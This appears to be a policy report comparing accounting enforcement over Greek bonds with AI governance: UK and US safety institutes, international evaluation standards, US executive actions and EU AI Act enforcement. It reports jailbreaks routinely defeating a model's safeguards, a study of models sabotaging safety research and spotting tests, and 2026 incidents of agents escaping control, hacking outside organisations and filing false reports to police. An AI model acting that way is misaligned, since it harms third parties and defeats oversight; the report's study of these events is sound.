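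On 28 July, ESMA asked companies for more transparency about their holdings and noted that authoritative interpretation was a matter for the Interpretations Committee. The first challenge to the valuations came on 4 August, in a letter to ESMA from Hans Hoogervorst, the IASB's chairman. He wrote that some companies were using the July plan or their own models to value bonds that IAS 39 required them to value at market prices. The Accountant reported that the IASB does not normally comment on how companies apply its standards, but that Hoogervorst thought the inconsistency justified doing so.

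Some of these companies replied that the market had dried up. Hoogervorst answered that trading had decreased but not stopped. His letter named no company or country. It leaked to the press, and the IASB then published it at the end of August. Fox Business' *Banks criticized over level of Greek writedowns* reported an unnamed source's claim that the concern was about BNP Paribas and the French insurer CNP Assurances.

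Meanwhile ESMA and the national enforcers collected the half-year accounts of 53 financial institutions and discussed them in the coordination sessions. They published the results on 25 November, 16 weeks after Hoogervorst's letter, in ESMA's *Sovereign Debt in IFRS Financial Statements* (2011). Of the 34 institutions with bonds available for sale, 20 used market prices, three used models based on the prices of similar instruments, and four used models based on inputs that could not be observed in a market. Three recorded no loss in profit. ESMA could not tell what the other four had done.

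ESMA concluded that Greek bonds due before July 2020 were already impaired on 30 June, so holders should have recorded a loss whether or not they had joined the July plan. Trading data from the Bank of Greece showed an active market for only some of the bonds. Companies should therefore have used market prices for those and models based on observable prices for the rest. This largely supported Hoogervorst. For bonds that companies meant to hold until repayment, ESMA accepted the 21% figure as a reasonable estimate in some circumstances.

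ESMA's opinion was one element for national enforcers to consider when they decided their own cases, and ESMA did not order anyone to correct their accounts. The 21% figure was also out of date by then, because on 26 October European leaders had asked investors to accept a 50% cut in the bonds' face value.

The delay hurt investors most. For almost four months they could not properly compare half-year accounts, in the middle of a banking crisis, when they badly needed to know which banks were in trouble. Banks that had written their bonds down to market prices also looked weaker than competitors that had not.

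The opinion came before companies prepared their full-year accounts. Mondo Visione's *ESMA Publishes Review Of Accounting Treatment Of Greek Sovereign Debt* (2012) reports that in July 2012 ESMA reviewed 42 institutions with a total exposure of about €80 billion and found that their losses were now largely consistent. The shared position may have helped, but Greece's finances had also worsened so much that companies had less room to be optimistic. Greece announced the terms of the final exchange on 21 February 2012, before some companies had finished their accounts. Disclosure is a better test because the crisis did not determine what companies disclosed, and the results there were poor. IAS Plus' *ESMA publishes review of accounting for Greek sovereign debt* (2012) notes that only a few companies disclosed their gross holdings and when the bonds fell due, although ESMA had twice asked for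 more transparency.

The exchange raised a new question about whether the new bonds continued the old ones or replaced them. This time ESMA asked the Interpretations Committee, which concluded in September 2012 that companies should remove the old bonds from their accounts. ESMA had also wanted general guidance for lenders on debt restructurings, and warned that the standard might be harder to enforce without it.

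### What the method needs, and what AI regulators have

The enforcers could compare the 53 institutions because all of them had to follow IAS 39. The GDPR and the EU's AI Act likewise give regulators in every member state the same text. American states each pass their own AI laws, so an agreement between two attorneys general about the meaning of "reasonable care" would help little if their statutes used the words differently. AI safety institutes can agree on how to test a model, but most have no common legal rule to apply and no cases to decide.

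AI regulators could arrange regular meetings fairly easily, since data protection authorities already meet in the European Data Protection Board and the AI Act set up a board of member states' representatives. But they lack the accounting enforcers' routine of bringing in undecided cases every few weeks, with a searchable record of how earlier ones ended. The Data Protection Board's opinion on AI models, for instance, needed a formal request from Ireland. Accounting enforcers built their record over two decades, starting with standards that auditors already knew well, and AI regulators have far fewer decisions to share.

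Confidentiality matters because an enforcer will not discuss a company's unpublished arguments if they may appear in the newspapers. EU regulators already have duties of professional secrecy. The leaked letter of 2011 shows how easily companies can be identified from a document that doesn't name them. An AI developer would have more to lose than a bank, since its file might describe an unfixed security weakness or how it trained its model. Anonymous publication would also be harder because there are only a handful of large developers, so a description of the product might identify the company.

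Accounting enforcers have two further advantages over AI regulators. Companies publish their accounts, so an enforcer in another country can spot the same problem without opening an investigation, whereas much of the evidence about an AI system stays inside the company. Accounting enforcers can also usually let a company correct a mistake in its next annual report. The Garante banned ChatGPT ten days after a data leak, and a correction a year later could not have replaced the ban. ESMA's exception for deadlines is narrow, so AI regulators who copied the procedure would need a broader one that let them stop a harmful practice before discussing the final decision.

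## AI safety institutes: technical agreement without the power to punish

AI safety institutes are government bodies whose staff can test an advanced AI model before its public release, if the developer agrees. Unlike the accounting enforcers, they do not decide cases. Governments set them up because they believed a state has to understand AI systems before it can regulate them well.

### What the UK and US institutes do

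The British government opened the first institute in November 2023. According to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), it was to test advanced models, research how to make AI safer, and help governments, companies and researchers exchange information voluntarily. It would advise ministers, but it would not be a regulator, declare any model safe or take responsibility for release decisions. At the time, developers ran most tests of the leading models themselves, and nobody outside could verify the results.

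The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has recruited from OpenAI and Google. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) shows four of its experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used their own algorithm. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, that the institute had over a hundred technical experts.

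The American counterpart belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and, after two name changes, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

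### A joint test in 2024

The two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes their separate but complementary tests of the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and of its safeguards against misuse. The institutes asked the model questions, gave it tasks to complete with software tools, had scientists review its work, and tried to trick it into answering malicious requests. They compared its scores with those of the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o.

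| Test | Tester | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving another AI model (100% = the most that humans achieved) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% |

Some of these gaps mean little. In the American hacking test, the two models differed by a single challenge, and the institutes warned that small differences could fall within the margin of error. On multiple-choice biology research questions, the model did about as well as the others but mostly far worse than human experts. When the American testers gave it specialist software, it sometimes beat the experts. The British institute chose not to publish its biology results.

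The clearest finding was that testers could get past the safeguards. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked. The British testers also used private jailbreaks, and they too could routinely get past the safeguards.

Anthropic received the findings before it released the model, but the institutes had no power to demand access, more testing time, a fix or a delay. They could only decide what to tell Anthropic and what to publish. A regulator with full powers might not have stopped the release either, because other companies' models had the same weakness and the institutes called their results preliminary.

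Voluntary testing has since led to some fixes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that both institutes tested several versions of the company's defence against jailbreaks before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and that their findings helped to strengthen the defence. This is the company's own account, and developers have little reason to publicise advice they ignored.

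How much the testers can see also depends on the company. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at the British institute, placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company to test whether the models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell a test from real use. The testers could read the full written reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. Signs that a model suspects a test may appear only in its reasoning, so the comparison between the two companies' models is uneven.

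### How ten governments agreed on methods

In November 2024 the UK, the US, the EU, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later, at a meeting in San Diego, they made the UK the coordinator and dropped "safety" from the name. The group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name fits the narrower task of measuring what a model can do. Governments can agree on how to do that even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is or whether to regulate it.

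Members discussed methods with companies and researchers in San Diego, and the network published the result in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement:

- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it.
- They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test.
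- They should decide whether they are measuring a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
- They should check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts.
- They should describe each test separately in the report.
- Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.
- Reports should give the uncertainty of each result, and tests should resemble real use.
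- Tests should consider different languages and cultures, because a safeguard that works in one may fail in another.

A regulator could turn most of this list into a form for companies to fill in. If a developer submitted a test report without stating its purpose or the uncertainty of its scores, the regulator could reject it and cite a standard that ten governments had already published, so the developer could hardly call the demand unusual. But the points are general, and a regulator would first have to answer several questions that the members left open. These are whether a test should rest on a "risk model" (a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm), what evaluators should test first when money is short, which details they should keep secret, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of the model alone.

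The American centre considerably influenced the text. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) notes that the consensus reflects much of the centre's own work, including a recent draft guide. Shared positions often start from one member's draft, and this one had at least been released for public comment. NIST described the aims of American participation as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

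### The best-practice document of July 2026

The network completed its first guidance document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that a computer grades, often with a second AI model. It takes them through the work in order:

1. The evaluator defines precisely which ability the test should measure and explains why the chosen tasks measure it.
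2. The evaluator looks for a suitable public test. Some are too easy to separate the best models, and a model may have seen the questions during training.
3. The evaluator fixes the procedure. The grading must be the same for every model, but the prompts may differ if the aim is to find out the most that each model can do.
4. The evaluator tries to bring out the model's full ability, which specialists call capability elicitation. A model that refuses half the questions may look much weaker than it is.
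5. The evaluator compares a sample of the automatic grades with human judgements, runs the test, keeps records and looks for errors.

Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its model solved only 10% of the tasks in a hacking test. Staff who had read this document would know to ask whether the testers tried different prompts after the model refused, and whether anyone checked the grades. They would not learn whether a model that scores 10% is too dangerous, because the document does not cover how to interpret results.

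The document also leaves out jailbreak testing, tests of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools), studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and tests of how a model tends to behave. The omitted areas include much of what worried governments in 2026, when agents broke into outside systems during tests. The 2024 joint test had already included jailbreaks and agent tasks.

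The network's document already has one connection to enforceable law. It refers to the requirement in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models that tests be valid and reproducible, and it explains in practical detail how an evaluator can meet part of that requirement. The code is voluntary, but it shows developers one accepted way to meet their duties under the AI Act. The EU is a member of the network, and its AI Office, unlike the institutes, can fine developers.

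The network took 20 months to produce this document, about as long as the European Data Protection Board took to get from its ChatGPT taskforce to its opinion on AI models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), individual members have since addressed some of the open questions in their own papers. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. Canada's argued for publishing as much as possible except details that could help attackers, and France's argued for starting with quick tests that could change a decision. These are not yet shared positions. The network plans to work on agents next.

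### The US order on voluntary testing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

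The order gave NIST, the home of the American centre, only a consulting role. A classified test also cannot meet the network's principle that others should be able to repeat the work, though the network had accepted that evaluators must keep some details secret. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the framework voluntary in form but noted how much official machinery came with it. The order ruled out using its section on the framework to create mandatory licensing or approval before release.

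On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the version Anthropic made for the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the result as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the controls forced both models out of public access.

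Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wide release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had completed the voluntary framework by its August deadline. The White House did not publish the text.

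### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a "de facto licensing system". He made this argument first for the think tank and again in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), on the legal website Lawfare. In his view, the export controls, the request to OpenAI and the secret framework together let the president decide when a powerful model may reach the public, though no single step created a licence. A company that has watched the government restrict a competitor's product will find it hard to refuse a voluntary request.

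There is good evidence of pressure, since OpenAI publicly called the limited launch bad news and did it anyway. Conner cannot show that fear of export controls was its reason, because a company might also cooperate if it accepts that a new model could be dangerous. He says the controls starkly contradict the June order. But the two can be legally compatible, because the clause against licensing limits only one section of the order and export controls rest on other law. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

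His strongest complaint is about secrecy. A company that needs a normal licence can read the conditions and challenge a refusal, but nobody outside a small circle knows which models this framework covers or who has seen it. When crypto firms complained of unclear law, the SEC could at least cite the Howey test and a published report. An AI developer outside the circle has no text to help it work out what the government wants, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat competitors alike.

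### The October reporting mandate

In September 2026, after AI agents had escaped their makers' control, the president asked the leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact. On 9 October, his new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Anthropic had just disclosed that, during tests, its models had submitted false information to a police force and visa applications to the State Department. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes the task force's statement that this process "is not optional".

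It is unclear how binding the mandate is. The statement named no penalty or statute, but it mentioned a memorandum of understanding with the companies and called reporting a national security obligation. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair who cancelled the Rytr order, helps lead the task force. His agency could perhaps sue a company that publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one, though nobody has tried this.

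The duty also came before its terms were defined. A few days after the statement, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design the reporting process. The next day NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the central term, "control incident," means that an AI agent took significant actions nobody instructed and thereby broke through limits its operator had set, even if no one outside the company was affected. Events in which an attacker tricked the agent into acting do not count. The agencies also defined near-misses and asked companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and look for root causes.

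These practices are useful guidance, but they are narrower than the mandate, which covers all "incidents". It is also unclear what "immediately" means. Anthropic's model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, the company noticed in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The delay was short if measured from the discovery, but the police complained of a delay of about two months. A company cannot report what it has not noticed, so a fair rule would have to specify how closely companies must monitor their agents.

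Hoefer also points to a conflict between reporting and liability. The most useful report explains what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards were too weak. Prosecutors and people suing the company would want the same information. In November the task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This would encourage reports, but it would disadvantage people harmed in an incident if regulators then took no action on their behalf.

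### The American centre's independence

While the government's role grew, its testing centre weakened. In April 2026 the centre's new director lost the job within days of being hired. A replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director. The centre also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

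In an Associated Press report that ABC News carried on 8 November, two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Neither side has much evidence yet, and the White House did not answer specific questions. Outsiders could look for signs of interference when the centre published its results, but now they cannot.

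The American changes could also delay the British institute's access to models, because under the June order developers give American agencies access before other trusted partners. Conner lists as an unanswered question whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was now evaluating the latest models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The institute, which tests American models by agreement, therefore seems to need Washington's cooperation as well as the developers'.

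### Whether voluntary work has to come first

The best argument for starting the institutes without enforcement powers is that nobody knew how to test these models. A regulator that had fined Anthropic over the 2024 results would have relied on methods its own testers called preliminary. Narayan recalled in his speech that Britain's early child labour laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and that Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833. This shows that laws need expert staff, but not that the staff should work without powers, because the inspectors of 1833 could enter a mill and punish its owner.

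Supporters also argue that companies speak more openly to a body that cannot punish them. Anthropic did let the institutes test unfinished defences, which it might have hesitated to show a regulator. But the institutes could not punish OpenAI either, and it did not let the British testers read GPT-5's reasoning. OpenAI may have had sound commercial reasons, but the institutes' lack of powers did not secure them equal access to both companies.

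The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, argued in July 2026 that the UK's AI institute had built world-class technical skill but remained cut off from regulatory action. It proposed a separate regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). Keeping the testers separate from the regulator would preserve some of the companies' trust, though companies would still ask which findings the testers pass on.

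The argument for keeping duties voluntary is stronger for some duties than for others. A law that requires models to be "adequately safe" is hard to enforce fairly until experts agree how to measure safety, and the network's work brings that closer. Requiring a developer to give government testers access 30 days before release needs no such agreement, because a company can know in advance whether it has complied. Governments could have required access in 2023 and left the safety standard until later, so the lack of testing methods does not explain why access stayed voluntary.

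In exchange, they might have had to accept some loss of trust and some delayed products. They would also have needed a legislature willing to act, and developers might have withheld models from a smaller market such as Britain. That is a serious risk for a government without a leading AI company of its own. But going without a law is also risky, as the events of 2026 show. The American government changed who tests models, in what order and how secretly, without passing one.

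### Whether the UK has legislated

In August 2026, Narayan still defended the voluntary system but would not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). By October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as on a delicate path as calls for regulation grew louder. On 12 October the government announced that it would consider changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including ways to report serious AI incidents and near-misses.

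Within days the government had tabled a much broader clause. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, require them to run tests and impose sanctions if they refused. A developer could come under the law as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith objects that the government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, leaving Parliament about a day to examine it.

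She also warns that regulation delays access to new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. These figures are weak evidence against the clause, because the UK had no power to require model tests in that period. Something else must have caused its delays, perhaps data protection law or commercial choices. But the figures do show that companies are already willing to delay or withhold models in Britain, and British users would lose out if the new powers made them more so.

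Parliament was due to debate the clause on 26 October. Until then the UK had given its institute no legal power over developers, and it is unclear whether the clause has since become law.

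## General-purpose AI models in the EU: a year of duties before penalties

The EU had already passed a law creating legal powers over AI developers by the time Britain began to debate them. Its AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The duties started on 2 August 2025, and the powers to investigate and fine followed a year later. During that year, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could ask companies to cooperate but not compel them.

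### The dates in the Act

Article 113 sets the timetable, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives its amended text. The chapter on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. So did the chapter on penalties, except for Article 101, which allows the Commission to fine the providers of these models. The provisions on investigating these providers applied from the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026. Companies that had a model on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply. When legislators postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems in 2026, they did not change these dates.

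The year to August 2026 was a grace period for newer models, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) calls it one. The CNIL had declared its grace period for cookies itself and had to defend it in court. EU legislators wrote this one into the law, so nobody could sue the AI Office for failing to use powers it did not yet have. For older models the extra time is a postponement, because the duties do not yet apply to them. Developers replace their leading models so often that many of the older ones will probably be out of use before the deadline.

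All providers must document their models, give information to authorities and to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also notify the AI Office, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the models against cyberattack, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI as examples of such harm.

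Some of these duties are much clearer than others. Anyone can check whether a company has published a training summary, and the Commission supplied a standard form for it. Deciding whether a company has reduced a systemic risk far enough takes judgement.

It is uncertain whether the Commission can fine a company for a breach that began and ended during the first year. Under its procedural rules, the Commission can impose a fine within five years of a breach, or of its end if the breach is continuing. A company that released a model in late 2025 and still has no training summary therefore risks a fine. But a company that skipped a risk assessment in October 2025 and completed it the following June could argue that the Commission had no power to fine it at the time.

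### The powers, from a letter to a recall

The Commission's powers rise in severity:

1. **Information.** Under Article 91, the Commission may request a provider's documentation and anything else it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.
2. **Evaluation.** Under Article 92, the AI Office may test a model when the information is insufficient or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It must first consult the board of member states' representatives. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the source code.
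3. **Corrective measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, or reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern.
4. **Restriction, withdrawal or recall.** The same article lets the Commission request that a provider limit a model's availability or take it off the market.
5. **Fines.** Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that acted intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that ignores an information request.

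For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with a provider before requesting information, access or measures. If the provider of an advanced model offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. It can reopen the case if the provider breaks the promise. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by offering remedies.

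*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand the same access as a company's own employees have, including access to the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that it cannot watch the testers at work. OpenAI did not let British testers read GPT-5's reasoning, whereas the AI Office could insist on reading it.

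The regulation also allows interim measures. If there is an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens a formal case. This power suits AI much better than the narrow exception for deadlines available to European accounting enforcers. Before fining a company, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

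The Commission imposes the fines itself, so a company cannot escape a case by opening an office in another member state, as OpenAI in effect did when the Court of Rome annulled its Italian fine.

### Who wrote the code of practice

The companies and the AI Office agreed on much of what the duties mean through the voluntary code of practice. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission. They came from model developers, companies that build on the models, civil society and universities. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, who chaired four working groups and wrote the text. A first draft appeared in November 2024 and a third in March 2025. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties started.

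Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission said these would follow Chatham House rules, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not say who said it. The AI Office promised summary minutes to everyone taking part in the drafting. Member states also had their own workshops.

The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The code's drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall into that group, according to recommendations to the AI Office published by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission and the member states' board both found the code adequate for showing compliance.

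The European Commission also published its own *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which explain, for example, when a model counts as general-purpose and when a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission says they will guide its enforcement.

### What signing brings

A company that signs the code can show compliance by following it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and will treat signatories that need time to carry out every measure as acting in good faith. The Commission must take the commitments into account when it sets a fine. A signatory may withdraw at any time.

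Companies that do not sign the code have to report what other means they use to comply. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which they compare their own measures with those in the code. It also warns them to expect more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

Some 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21, with no reason given for the drop. The 21 include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer has signed.

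Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. It has to prove in some other way that it meets its copyright and transparency duties.

Because of the gap analysis, even companies that rejected the code are measured against it. Meta could raise an objection like the one French trade associations won on cookie walls, where the court held that the CNIL could not use guidelines to create a general ban. The objection would be weak if the Commission really considered other ways of complying, as it says it will, but much stronger if it treated every departure from the code as a breach.

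### Dialogues before formal requests

During the first year, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it questions a company about how it assesses and reduces risk, and suggests improvements. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes them as "a first tool of choice". It says they will continue after August 2026 and perhaps intensify, with formal powers in reserve if talking is not enough.

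Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, calls the approach before August 2026 "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He saw it from the providers' side. Outsiders have little evidence to judge it by, because the Commission's account gives no example of a company changing a practice after a dialogue.

The signatories also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the code consistently. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how data on people's use of released models could improve risk assessments, according to CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The agenda also covered the crawlers that copy web pages for training and how copyright owners can opt out.

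### The requests of 24 August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, discussed them two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, without naming any. The companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

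One set of questions, on safety and security, went only to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out others because it had already been in very close dialogue with them. The questions covered:

- how the company protects its model and buildings, so that neither a person nor an AI system can steal the model;
- how much access it gives to outside evaluators;
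- what it does with safety recommendations from outside;
- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

In the other set, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the form on their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had reported that many developers had published only incomplete information about their data, or none.

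Mätzler writes that each letter was titled "Simple request for information". A company must still answer, though according to Euractiv, one that ignored the letter would get a second request before it risked a fine. Mätzler infers from the questions that the AI Office expects companies to have used the year to work out which duties apply to them, prepare their documents, and either sign the code or find another way to comply.

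AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* describes the letters as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. In *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, a Commission spokesman says that dialogue with the companies continues. The Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received the formal requests.

The next public step came in October, when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, though lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the AI Office sent information requests because the documents the companies had volunteered were not enough. Virkkunen said the requests dealt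 with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. She had listed the same subjects in August, so Euronews may have been describing the same letters.

As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have published no replies, opened no formal proceedings and imposed no fines on a provider of a general-purpose model.

### What the year gained

The dialogues helped the AI Office decide whom to question. By August 2026 it knew which companies had not answered its questions, and it could write to them within three weeks. A regulator without those contacts would have had to send every company the same questions or wait for complaints.

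Companies will also find it hard to claim they lacked fair notice. They had the law, the guidelines and the code before the duties began, and then a year in which they could not be fined for mistakes. Google was in a similar position when the CNIL fined it over the refusal button on its cookie banner. The AI Act reached that point in half the time because the drafting ran alongside the legal timetable.

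The AI Office needed the year too. The Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who can alert the Office to dangerous models, first met shortly before August 2026. The Commission adopted its procedural rules on 20 July, and they took effect on 10 August, after the enforcement powers did. If fines had been possible in August 2025, the Office would have had no settled procedure for imposing them. But the Commission finished these rules less than two weeks before the enforcement powers began, so an earlier deadline might have made it work faster.

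### What the year cost

The duty to publish training summaries is the clearest case against delaying penalties. The duty is plain, and the Commission had provided a form. A year later it still had to write to more than 30 companies about copyright and missing information or unanswered questions. Some of these companies may not have broken the rules, because they may offer only older models, which have until 2027, or may have published the form but ignored an informal question. Still, authors and publishers who wanted to know whether a developer had used their work lost out. The Commission did not need a year to work out what compliance with such a duty means, and a small early fine might have done more than dialogue.

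The delay's effect on safety is harder to measure. In July 2026, days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" and accused Europe of responding with silence. The AI Office had to wait less than two weeks before it could demand documents about the incident. For the previous year, it had also been unable to demand a test of any model or inspect any company's security, but nobody can say whether a test would have exposed the weakness.

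Christoph compares the AI Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. The Digital Services Act's duties on risk and transparency applied to those platforms from August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but in his view platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission ask questions and pursue specific failures. In May 2026, he suggested that the AI Office send requests to every signatory to find gaps before they became accepted practice.

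The AI Office did not send its formal safety questions to some advanced developers because it already knew them well. This saves work, but informal answers are weaker evidence. Article 101 allows fines for misleading replies to a formal request, but probably not for misleading statements in a voluntary conversation. The developers with the best relations with the AI Office may therefore have put the least on record.

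### A small staff

The AI Office has 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, a Commission official told Soares. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger, with a hundred or more technical experts.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy group, which recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission can hire outside experts for evaluations, but Christoph notes that few people are qualified. It must also consider whether an expert has worked for a provider in the previous 12 months, which may reduce the choice further.

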